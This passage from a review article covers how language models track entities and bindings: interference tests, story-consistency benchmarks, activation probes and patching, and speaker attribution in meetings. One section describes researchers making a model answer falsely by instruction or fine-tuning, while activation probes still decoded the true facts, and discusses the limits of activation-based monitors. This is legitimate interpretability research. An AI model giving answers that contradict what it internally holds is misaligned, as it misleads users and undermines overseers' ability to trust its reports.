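Models also did better when the people in the line moved by a stated number of steps instead of swapping places. Rezaee and colleagues found that models often collected one person's moves and added them up, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without tracking everyone else. Adding up moves fails for swaps, because the effect of each swap depends on earlier ones. The method resembles the gathering strategy that Tang and colleagues found in the box task.

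### Many updates to the same entry

A log may also update one entry hundreds of times, leaving many old values in the text and only one current value. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories make newer ones harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted a standard experiment on this effect to language models.

The researchers gave each model a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley". The stream had 46 categories, or keys, each with between 3 and 400 successive values. They shuffled the updates so that no key appeared twice in a row, then asked for the latest value of every key. The models didn't have to compute anything, because each answer was the last value given for that key.

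Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates, *n*:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* · log *n*

Here *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Each doubling of *n* therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that drops from 90% to 80% between 10 and 20 updates would drop to 70% at 40 and 60% at 80. The largest models declined more slowly and still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates per key. In the next size group, accuracy had fallen to zero by that point for all but one model.

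The errors changed as the updates accumulated:

- **Few updates:** most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one.
- **More updates:** wrong answers came from much further back, and a few were values that the model had never seen.
- **Very many updates:** invented values became common, and many of the remaining errors were among the first few values given for the key.

To separate the effect of interference from that of input length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two keys but scored below 5% when asked about all 46. Input length therefore can't explain the whole decline. However, a question about 46 keys also requires a much longer answer, and the experiment didn't control for that.

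Longer values also made the task harder. With 20 updates per key, every model's accuracy fell below 40% when each value was a string of ten words. At 100 updates per key, telling a model partway through to forget a key's earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction.

### Do newer models still return old values?

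Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and Chattaraj and Raj (2026) later ran a similar experiment on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. The models were asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300 values per key, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on first values, although the gap was small for Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values on a summary measure with a maximum of about 188, while GPT-5 scored 186 and 99.

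Chattaraj and Raj also classified 9,753 wrong answers about the latest value of a key, from a wider set of 54 models. In 56.1% of them the model gave an earlier value of the same key, and in 42.5% it gave no value. Only 0.7% were values of a different key, and 0.2% were invented. This conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that invented values become common under heavy load. Part of the difference may arise because Chattaraj and Raj counted a value as invented only if it appeared nowhere in the stream.

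Wang and Sun also found that larger models resist interference better, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found no significant link between model size and resistance for latest values. Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, so their result is not strong evidence against an effect of size.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and usually asked about only one variable at a time. In their simplest test, 331 of the 333 errors made by an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, were old values of the right variable. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. GPT-5 did much worse in the test with 46 keys, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how many entries a model must report at once.

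Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-build logs with 2,048 operations that pass items among 16 slots. Each operation depends on the ones before it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18, and nine of its failures came from reaching the output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state, so they could read the state but often failed to work it out from the history.

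Claude Opus 4.8's unfinished answers are consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about written steps, since working through 2,048 dependent operations could require a very long answer. A short program can replay such a log exactly, so an agent that can run code may avoid the problem altogether. Guo and colleagues deliberately made these logs hard and do not present the scores as failure rates for working agents.

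In a smaller test, the log included operations that took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Claude Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 questions right, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect appeared in the log at the point where it happened. The sample is small. Real logs have the same delay whenever an agent proposes a change and someone approves it later.

### Contradictions in generated stories

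In all these tests, a model answers questions about a text that someone else supplied. When a model writes, it must also stay consistent with facts it made up. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that measures this with 2,000 prompts for stories of about 8,000 to 10,000 words.

A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks each story. It extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes the evidence for each contradiction it reports. It sorts the errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

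- **Facts and details:** a character's appearance, name or age changes, or numbers don't agree.
- **Timeline and plot:** dates conflict, a character is in two places at once, or an effect has no cause.
- **Characters:** someone forgets a close friend or suddenly gains a skill.
- **World and setting:** a city moves, or magic breaks its own rules.
- **Narration and style:** the story switches between "I" and "she", or the tone changes for no reason.

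The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, so a story with two errors in 8,000 words scores 2.5. The benchmark averages these scores over all of a model's stories. The table shows some of the models, most of them from 2025.

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per 10,000 words | Facts and details | Timeline and plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
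| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.30 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

GPT-5 averaged 0.09 detected errors per story, so at least 91% of its stories had none. The scores of models that wrote very short stories are harder to interpret, because a single error in a 1,241-word story counts as about 8 errors per 10,000 words, and a short story has fewer facts to contradict. The number of errors per story rose roughly in proportion to length.

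Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster around the middle of stories, between 40% and 60% of the way through, but their averages are somewhat earlier. For six of the seven subtypes they analysed, the original fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through and the contradiction 34% to 49%. Two passages picked at random would on average fall one third and two thirds of the way through, so the facts and their detected contradictions are earlier and closer together than chance would suggest. This gives little support to the idea that models make most of their errors near the end, but a checker that tends to miss late contradictions would produce the same pattern.

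In a test on 200 stories that another model wrote with 1,000 deliberate errors, the checker found only 550 of the errors, though 88% of its reports were correct. If it performed the same way on ordinary stories, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the number reported. Two professional writers each found about 14% of the errors on average, but they had to check 200 stories in two days.

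Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a model makes by accident. And the checker comes from the same company as GPT-5, the model that scored best, so it could miss the same kinds of errors that GPT-5 does. The benchmark is better for detecting large differences between models, such as the one between GPT-5 and Kimi K2, than for counting contradictions exactly.

### Stories with a player

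*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency in interactive stories using NCP-Bench, a benchmark that turns 100 film synopses into games. One model narrates while another plays a character who tries to skip ahead or change what has already happened. For example, the player may claim to have a key that the narrator has just placed inside a locked room.

The benchmark keeps a list of current facts and a list of plot rules, such as that a character must remain undercover until someone exposes him. After each turn, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also plays the character, checks whether the narrator's reply contradicts a listed fact, breaks a plot rule or ignores the player's action. If a second check confirms a violation, the game ends. Otherwise, it can continue for up to 100 turns.

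GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its games still free of violations after 20 turns. That works out to about a 4% chance of a violation per turn, if the risk is constant. The games GPT-5.2 narrated lasted 33 turns on average, compared with three for Kimi K2.5.

Contradicted facts were the most common problem. They occurred in 40% of the games narrated by GPT-5.2 and 68% of those by Qwen3-235B, and the other four models fell in between. One game can end with more than one kind of violation.

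A difficult player explains only part of this. When the player cooperated, games narrated by GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22. The share of games with a contradicted fact fell only from 60% to 56%, though the longer games had more turns in which a contradiction could occur. The share with a broken plot rule fell from 26% to 9%.

Three different models used as checkers found contradicted facts in similar shares of GPT-4o-mini's games (60%, 64% and 67%), but they differed more on broken plot rules, with rates from 26% to 41%. Human experts reviewed 100 final verdicts and disputed four, all about whether a fact had legitimately changed. Reviewing final verdicts is a good way to catch false alarms, but it could easily miss contradictions that the checker overlooked earlier in a game. Errors also carry forward, because the checker compares each reply with a list of facts that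 a model extracted from earlier replies.

### Which errors are binding errors?

Most errors in the interference tests are outdated values of the right key. Models very rarely answer with a value from another key, but the design of these tests makes that error unlikely. Each key is a category and each value is an example of it, so a model can rule out "valley" as an answer about visual art without tracking anything. It couldn't do this with a log of what several agents did, where any action could plausibly belong to any agent.

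Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music and learning. When a different preference had changed just before the question, the model gave an outdated value 16.0% of the time and a value from another preference 16.5% of the time. When the user also mentioned the old preference again near the question, the model gave an outdated value at least 75.5% of the time. Some of these mentions could be read as a change of mind, but even when the text clearly marked them as past, the rate was 25.5%. A status report that recaps earlier problems could cause the same confusion.

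The question format can also hide what kind of error a model makes. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate on open and multiple-choice questions, but it returned an old preference in 82.1% of its failures on open questions and 29.4% of those on multiple choice.

Some errors fit both definitions. If Alice swaps her apple for Bob's banana, a model that still places the apple with Alice is both using outdated information and assigning Bob's apple to the wrong person. Researchers can't separate the two causes from an accuracy score alone, but they could check whether wrong answers match the opening arrangement or are spread across the other people.

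Binding errors are harder to identify in the writing benchmarks, because these classify errors by subject or by the rule they break, not by where the wrong value came from. In one ConStory-Bench example, Dorian has blue eyes, but later he and his twin Kael have "matching emerald eyes". This would be a binding error if the story had already given Kael emerald eyes and the model transferred them to Dorian. If the model made up a new colour, it would be an invented attribute. The checker reports an appearance mismatch in both cases.

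Other subtypes, such as changes of tone and abandoned plots, have little to do with binding. In NCP-Bench, a narrator that ignores the player's action makes an omission, and one that reveals the villain too early breaks a rule about order. A character who moves from a bridge to a doorway without explanation may be in a place where the story had put no one. So neither benchmark measures how many contradictions are binding errors.

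### Why a good reader can be an inconsistent writer

A reading test with a few objects usually has a question about only one of them. A long story may refer to hundreds of facts, and one mistake is enough to create a contradiction. Suppose a model gets each reference right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get all 100 of 100 references right only 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37% of the time. The 42% survival rate in NCP-Bench is therefore compatible with near-perfect scores on short stories, even if models track entities equally well when reading and writing.

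Writing a story probably also differs from answering questions about one. A question such as "Where is the letter?" includes the entity and the kind of fact to look up, but a half-written sentence about Dorian's angry stare contains no cue to check his eye colour. The experiments on boxes suggest that models often gather facts only when a question requires them, so a model writing a story may never gather the relevant fact. This is an inference, because those experiments did not study story writing.

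Li and colleagues found some evidence that errors arise where the model has several plausible ways to continue. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. In two Qwen3 models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. But passages with names, dates and numbers may be harder to predict even when they are correct, and the comparison does not control for this.

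A follow-up question would help distinguish these explanations. After a model writes that Dorian has emerald eyes, a researcher could ask it what colour his eyes were when he first appeared. If it answers "blue", it can still retrieve the original fact but must have failed to use it while writing.

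## Can a model hold the right binding and still answer wrongly?

Asking a model about Dorian's eyes afterwards tests its memory only through its answers. With open models, researchers can also check whether the activations contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

A value is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and the model uses it if changing it there would change the answer. When a model answers wrongly because it fails to use a decodable value, the information reached the activations but something later went wrong, so the error isn't simple ignorance. It isn't necessarily a lie either, since a lookup can go to the wrong token without any intent. Decodability and use are easy to confuse, and much of the evidence shows only that a value is decodable.

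### A slot for the previous entity

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether one token can hold information about two entities at once. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each description had four sentences and implied one of 15 traits, for example by mentioning that someone collects smooth stones. They recorded the activation at the end of every sentence, in layer 45 of 64.

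An ordinary linear probe looks for each trait in one direction. It would miss a trait that the model represents in one way for the character it is reading about and in another way for the character before. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe from several linear classifiers, called slots, which can each look for the same traits in different directions. For each character *e*, a routing layer uses the activation *h* to decide how much weight, α<sub>*e*,*k*</sub>, to give slot *k*. If *W<sub>k</sub>* contains the weights of slot *k*, the predicted probabilities for that character's traits are

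*p<sub>e</sub>* = softmax(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> α<sub>*e*,*k*</sub> · *W<sub>k</sub>h*)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers did not assign the slots any roles. They trained the whole probe to predict the traits of every character described so far and then looked at which slots it had come to rely on.

When the probe had four slots, one specialised in the character that the current sentence describes and another in the character just before. The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first in the prompt, whose trait the probe could still read much later. The two main slots used almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. Over all characters and positions, accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0%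 with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose similarly from one slot to two in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B.

If Bob's description follows Alice's, the activations at Bob's tokens also contain Alice's trait. Bogdan and Lindsey tested what the model does with this information, using short lists in which Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, and so on through Carol, David and Elaine. They changed the information about the previous entity and recorded the effect on four kinds of question, with 200 prompts for each.

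| Question | Effect of changing the previous-entity slot |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Moves the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Moves the answer |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | None |

For the question about order, they wrote a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. Copying the activations at Bob's and David's tokens from that list into the original run pushed the answer from Bob towards David. Copying the key vectors had more effect than copying the value vectors, so attention heads seem to find Bob by searching for a token whose previous entity is Alice.

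Patching would not have worked for the question about opposites, because an activation at "cool" taken from a list where Alice was uncool might already contain the conclusion that the two traits conflict. The researchers instead added a direction meaning "the previous character is uncool" to the activation at Bob's trait. The model became more likely to report a conflict when they added the direction to the input of the MLPs, but not when they added it to the keys and values. The MLPs at Bob's tokens therefore apparently compare the two traits.

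For the last two questions, patching Alice's own tokens did change the answer, so the method could detect an effect. The previous-entity slot held the information that someone was tall, and the model used that slot for other purposes, but not to answer a direct question about that trait. Whether a model uses a piece of information therefore has to be tested for each kind of question. Not using the slot did no harm here, because the model could still read Alice's trait at her own tokens.

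### Two subjects and one object

Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote passages in which the model can't store the two pairings at separate tokens, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". The model can't link either person to "food" until it reaches that word, so it has to record both facts, that Alice prepares food and that Bob consumes it, at that token or at the full stop.

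They compared this with two control forms. The separated form gives each fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", so each pairing has its own object token. The flipped form, "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", still has two people and one object, but the names come after the object, so the model can record one pairing at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". If the difficulty came from two people sharing an object, the flipped form should be just as hard.

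The test had 100 passages with four questions each. A model that stores only the nearer pairing at each object can still score 75% by answering both questions about consuming correctly and guessing on both questions about preparing. A score of 75% therefore doesn't rule out the limit that the test is supposed to reveal. The average also hides differences among the four questions, one of which was consistently harder than the rest.

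Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Qwen3-32B barely did better than guessing, and GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B failed as regularly as the other large open models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also struggled. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated form, and they did much better on the flipped form than on the original.

The controls are good evidence that the trouble comes from putting two pairings on one token. They do not show whether the failing models stored both pairings and could retrieve only one, or never stored the second. Bogdan and Lindsey had hoped to study how open models store two pairings together, but the open models couldn't do the task. The stronger commercial models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, keep the pairs in separate slots, or put one pairing on "food" and the other on the full stop. All the models had to answer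 immediately. A model that reasons in writing will often restate such a sentence as separate facts, which turns the hard form into the easy one.

### Answers that are present but not used

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for the right answer inside models that had given a wrong one. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and the model must give the value of KEY1. In the other, one key takes three values in turn, and the model must give the first. In the main runs, the filler also repeated a wrong answer 12 times.

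On their account, the model first encodes the right value and then has to report it, and the reporting can fail in two ways. In a Stage 2A error, also called a gating error, the model's top choice is not one of the roughly 50 candidate words at all. It might be a punctuation mark. In a Stage 2B error, or binding error, the model picks a candidate but the wrong one. Two differences between logits separate the cases:

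- gate margin = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token
- value margin = logit of the right candidate − highest logit of any wrong candidate

Suppose "banana" has a logit of 7, a comma has 6, and "apple", the right answer, has 5. The gate margin is 1 and the value margin is −2, so the model answers "banana" and makes a Stage 2B error. If the comma's logit were 8, the gate margin would be −1 and the model would make a Stage 2A error.

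Stage 2B accounted for 54% to 100% of the errors in the main runs, which used models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. That share depended heavily on the filler. When Karim and colleagues filled the gaps with a single repeated token instead, gating errors made up 79% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the two-key task at 256 tokens of filler and 99% at 512.

They then trained a linear probe on the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B's Stage 2B errors in the two-key task, with 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among the candidates. With 512 tokens, it did so 39% of the time. On the task with three values, it recovered the right value 35% of the time with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

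The 2% baseline is too low. The two-key prompt assigns only two values, so a probe that detected those two words could guess between them and be right half the time. It could do better by ruling out the word that the filler keeps repeating. The template also always asks about KEY1, so the probe never has to follow a change in the question. A score of 74% beats one in two, but 39% doesn't, and 35% on the other task is about what guessing among three assigned values would give. The result shows that the right word was often still readable, but it is weaker evidence that the model had bound the word to the right key.

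Patching gave more direct evidence that the errors arise late in the model. Karim and colleagues copied activations from runs with random filler into runs with the misleading filler. In Gemma-2-2b-it, one late attention layer restored 36% of the lost margin between the right answer and its competitor. Disabling one head helped the right answer and disabling another hurt it, so the heads had partly opposing effects.

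### Restating the binding

In another experiment, the researchers inserted the correct pairing into the filler every 128 tokens. The table shows accuracy over 400 prompts per row.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Original prompt | With restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First of three values | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
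| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of three values | 1,024 | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of three values | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |

In the first row, correct answers rose from 0 to 399. In the last row, restating the binding had almost no effect because the model had stopped producing any candidate words, which is a gating failure.

The experiment shows that these models can do the task when the fact is close to the question. It can't show that they had retained the fact, because restating it would help a model that had lost it just as much as one that had failed to use it. The two main figures also come from different lengths of filler. The probe's 74% is for 256 tokens, and Karim and colleagues give no probe result for the 1,024 tokens at which restatement worked so well. They designed two controls, inserting either an irrelevant statement in the same format or the wrong value,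 but they report results only for the correct value. The wrong-value control would be especially useful because it would show whether the model simply copies the last value in the text.

### Reading whole statements

A probe for one answer reveals little about the rest of a passage. Feng and colleagues tried to recover everything a passage said about two people, as a list of statements such as "Greg is a nurse". Researchers had previously probed for propositions one at a time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether a chest contains a key. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes detect names and attributes separately and then match them, so researchers don't need a new probe for every combination.

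The pairing step depends on finding the directions in which the model represents binding. The researchers first erased the pairing by moving both people's binding IDs to the midpoint between them, which should leave the model guessing between two answers. They then asked which small changes would bring the pairing back. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of the right answer after adding *x* to one name's activation and *y* to its attribute's, with the opposite changes for the other person. The matrix of second derivatives,

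*H* = ∇<sub>*x*</sub>∇<sub>*y*</sub>*F*(*x*, *y*),

shows which directions at the name work together with which directions at the attribute. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap pairings. Because the method derives these directions from changes in the model's answers, it has a causal basis that an ordinary classifier lacks.

Feng and colleagues compared the probes with the answers the model, Tulu-2-13b, gave when asked about each person. They also made the model answer falsely, either by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the passage or by fine-tuning it to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table shows how often each method got all six statements about a passage right.

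| Passage | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 26% |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish, fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% |

The instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers much less accurate but left the decoded statements almost unchanged. Many of the decoded statements in the last row were still right, despite the 9% figure. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of statements in both the decoded and the true set divided by the number in either. It was 0.68 after the fine-tuning, down from 0.78, while the overlap for the model's own answers was zero.

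In these cases the model had bound the facts in the passage, and those bindings could still be read. It answered falsely because it followed an instruction or a trained habit. But the researchers produced the false answers on purpose, so the results don't show how often models have the right bindings when they make ordinary mistakes.

The probes did less well in a third test. Feng and colleagues wrote passages that stated the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against the stereotype. The model's answers were biased towards the stereotype, and so were the probes' outputs, though much less. The bias apparently affected the bindings as well as the answers. If so, a monitor that reads activations would repeat some of the model's errors.

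Later work has extended only parts of this method. Ravulapalli and colleagues worked with eight pairs and 16 models, but their probe recovers the answer to one question rather than a list of statements. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe covers eight characters but only one trait for each. When Feng and colleagues tested their method with three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. They warned that the method might be too noisy for more than two people, and they left changes of state to future research.

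### Does decodable mean known?

Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so the probe may learn to compute something that the model never computes. Suppose an activation encodes that the build agent deleted three files and the review agent deleted five. A linear probe can learn to add the two numbers and output eight, even if no part of the model adds them. It would be odd to say that the model knows the total just because a probe can decode it.

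Several studies have found information that probes can decode but that has no apparent effect on a model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, even in unfamiliar sequences, but removing the directions the probes used hardly changed the models' behaviour. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes read a conversation partner's expertise most easily at layer 8, but changing that information had no effect until near layer 36. The study covered only one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why the layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to intervene.

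A probe can also pick up associations between words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) checks for this by repeating published analyses with static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. If a probe does as well on those as on the model's activations, its success isn't evidence that the model computed anything from the text.

Ravulapalli and colleagues' design addresses much of the concern that the probe, rather than the model, works out the binding. They paired nouns with actions at random in every prompt, so word associations could not reveal which action went with which noun, and their probe's answer depended on the noun in the question. The probe computes only a weighted sum, which generally can't pick one pair out of eight based on that noun, so most of the selection must already have happened inside the model. It remains unclear why the model did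 not give the selected action as its answer.

The obvious explanation is that the information gets lost between the last activation and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the final activation contains it exactly. The model converts that activation into these scores:

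| Right answer | Score for "0" | Score for "1" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time, while a probe on the activation is always right. But anyone who saw only the scores could also recover the right answer by checking whether the second score is −2 or −1, so the model goes wrong only because it picks the highest score.

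Karim and colleagues define routing efficiency as the information that the model's chosen candidate carries about the right answer, divided by the information that the model's activation carries about it. In the counterexample, this ratio is zero because the model always makes the same choice, even though the scores were missing no information. A low ratio therefore shows that the model chose poorly, but not where it went wrong.

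Ravulapalli and Chadha also ran the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, training one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores for the candidate answers. On 193 errors made late in the model's training, the activation decoder recovered 14% of the right answers and the score decoder recovered 18%. A finer measure of their predictions showed no clear difference. The decoders had only about 20 training examples per answer, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage. In 43 of the 193 errors, the right answer was the model's second choice, so some answers that look "held but not used" may have been close seconds.

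The evidence is mixed on whether activations are much better than the scores at revealing when a model is wrong, as they should be if they contain much that the scores lack. A common measure of error detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model on one task, where there was little room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that disagreement between probe and answer detected errors better than the model's confidence did, by 0.079. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's answers was only 0.025, which could be due to chance.

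### What causal tests can add

The best reply to the objection about probes is to change the decoded information and see whether the model's answer changes. When their probe and the model disagreed, Ravulapalli and colleagues added a vector to the activation at the end of the question. The vector pointed from the average activation for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. The method used no information about which answer was correct.

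Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 89.0%, reached only 89.7%. The push corrected 10% to 67% of errors, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 18% for random vectors of the same length. It also made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong. The direction the probe reads can therefore influence the output.

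That still doesn't prove that the model was using the direction before anyone pushed it. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the experiment at several points in the training of Pythia-1.4B, and added a version in which they supplied the right answer. After 8,000 training steps, pushing towards the supplied answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer repaired only 56. By step 143,000, the two methods repaired 241 and 174 of 271 errors, respectively. A model can therefore respond to a push towards the right answer well before a probe can reliably supply that answer. A successful repair shows that the model can act on the information, but only the probe can provide evidence that the model already had it.

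Failed repairs are just as hard to interpret. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect failures on medical questions, but adding fixed directions to the residual stream did not correct them. The signal appeared while the model was writing its response, so it was more useful for rejecting a finished answer than for steering one in advance. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected that an earlier value in a calculation was corrupt. Removing the value reduced the share of cases the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve proportionally. The probe may have detected a sign of the problem rather than its cause.

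A failed probe also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. In the stories about Bob and Carla, Llama-3-70B's last activation at one stage held only the drink's place in the order. A probe for the word "coffee" would have found nothing at that stage, even though the model was about to answer correctly.

Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe found the right action in 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors, the highest share for any model they tested, but fell below the guessing baseline in the weakest models. The share tended to be higher in models that did better on the task. When a later instruction replaced the original pairing, the probe did little better than the baseline on Pythia-1.4B's errors, so some errors that gave the outdated value may be failures to represent the current fact. These figures are averages over many errors, so they don't identify which wrong answers came from a model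 that held the right one.

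## Do models keep straight who said what and who promised what?

In a meeting or a group chat, the entities are people and agents, and the attributes are what each of them said, did or promised. Suppose Alice says she will send the client a budget by Friday, but an AI assistant records in its notes that Bob will. The notes now give Bob an obligation he never accepted and omit Alice's.

Suppose Alice promises to provide a budget, but a model's notes say Bob made the promise. Bob's task list now includes a task he didn't agree to, and Alice's omits one she did. Bob may discover his error when someone asks him for the budget. Alice's error is harder to notice because every task on her list is correct. If Bob had also made a promise and the notes swapped the two, each list would have one false task and one missing task. That would make four errors, even though the notes would contain both names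 and both promises.

### Errors that occur before a language model reads the text

A meeting assistant often works from audio, and the transcription software may attribute Alice's words to Bob before the transcript reaches a language model. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, measured how well such software tracks the same people across meetings.

The usual measure for one recording compares each speaker's transcript with what that person really said:

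error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and *N* is the number of words spoken. The software labels speakers anonymously, so the scoring matches labels to people in whichever way gives the lowest error. It makes a new match for each recording, so Alice can be "Speaker 1" on Monday and "Speaker 2" on Tuesday without penalty. Vispute and colleagues used the same formula but allowed only one matching for all recordings.

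Suppose Alice and Bob each speak 100 words in each of two meetings. The software gets every word right but swaps their labels in the second meeting. The usual error rate is zero. With a single matching of labels to speakers across both meetings, the error rate is about 50% if they use few of the same words, because 200 of the 400 words are under the wrong name.

The researchers tested eight systems on 129 office meetings with 12 recurring speakers and on two long dinner parties, which they cut into pieces of about five minutes. The table shows error rates for five of the systems.

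| System | Meetings: matched per recording | Meetings: one matching | Dinners: matched per recording | Dinners: one matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 35.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 74.2% |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5% | 44.8% | 56.4% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| SE-DiCoW | 25.6% | 32.2% | 56.9% | 83.9% |

ElevenLabs had the lowest error rate within individual pieces of the dinner recordings, but its error rate rose by 30 percentage points when each person had to keep the same identity across pieces. In the office meetings, PyannoteAI created 75 identities for the 12 people.

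These figures include ordinary mishearing, so they are not rates of misattribution. ElevenLabs got 30.4% of the words wrong in the office meetings even without speaker labels. ThyVoice is the researchers' own product. For all the other systems, they added the same voice-recognition service to link identities across recordings, so the table doesn't rank the products as customers would use them.

Overlapping speech is a particular risk. On 20 of the meetings, the researchers let ThyVoice identify voices from passages where several people talked at once. The error rate within recordings barely changed, from 42.5% to 42.9%, but the rate with one matching rose from 41.4% to 67.8%.

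A language model could summarise such a transcript without error and still attribute Alice's promise to Bob. Vispute and colleagues left it to future work to measure how often these errors assign a task to the wrong person.

### Guessing the speaker from the words

Speech language models take audio directly, so they could use people's voices to work out who is talking. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 such models do this, using about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on short recordings with four speakers on average.

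One type of question quotes a line and asks which other line the same person said. A model could often guess from the content, since a person who asks about the budget may well be the one who complains about costs. So the researchers made a second version of each recording, with one line spoken in a clone of another speaker's voice. This changes the right answer but not the words. A model that ignores voices will give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong.

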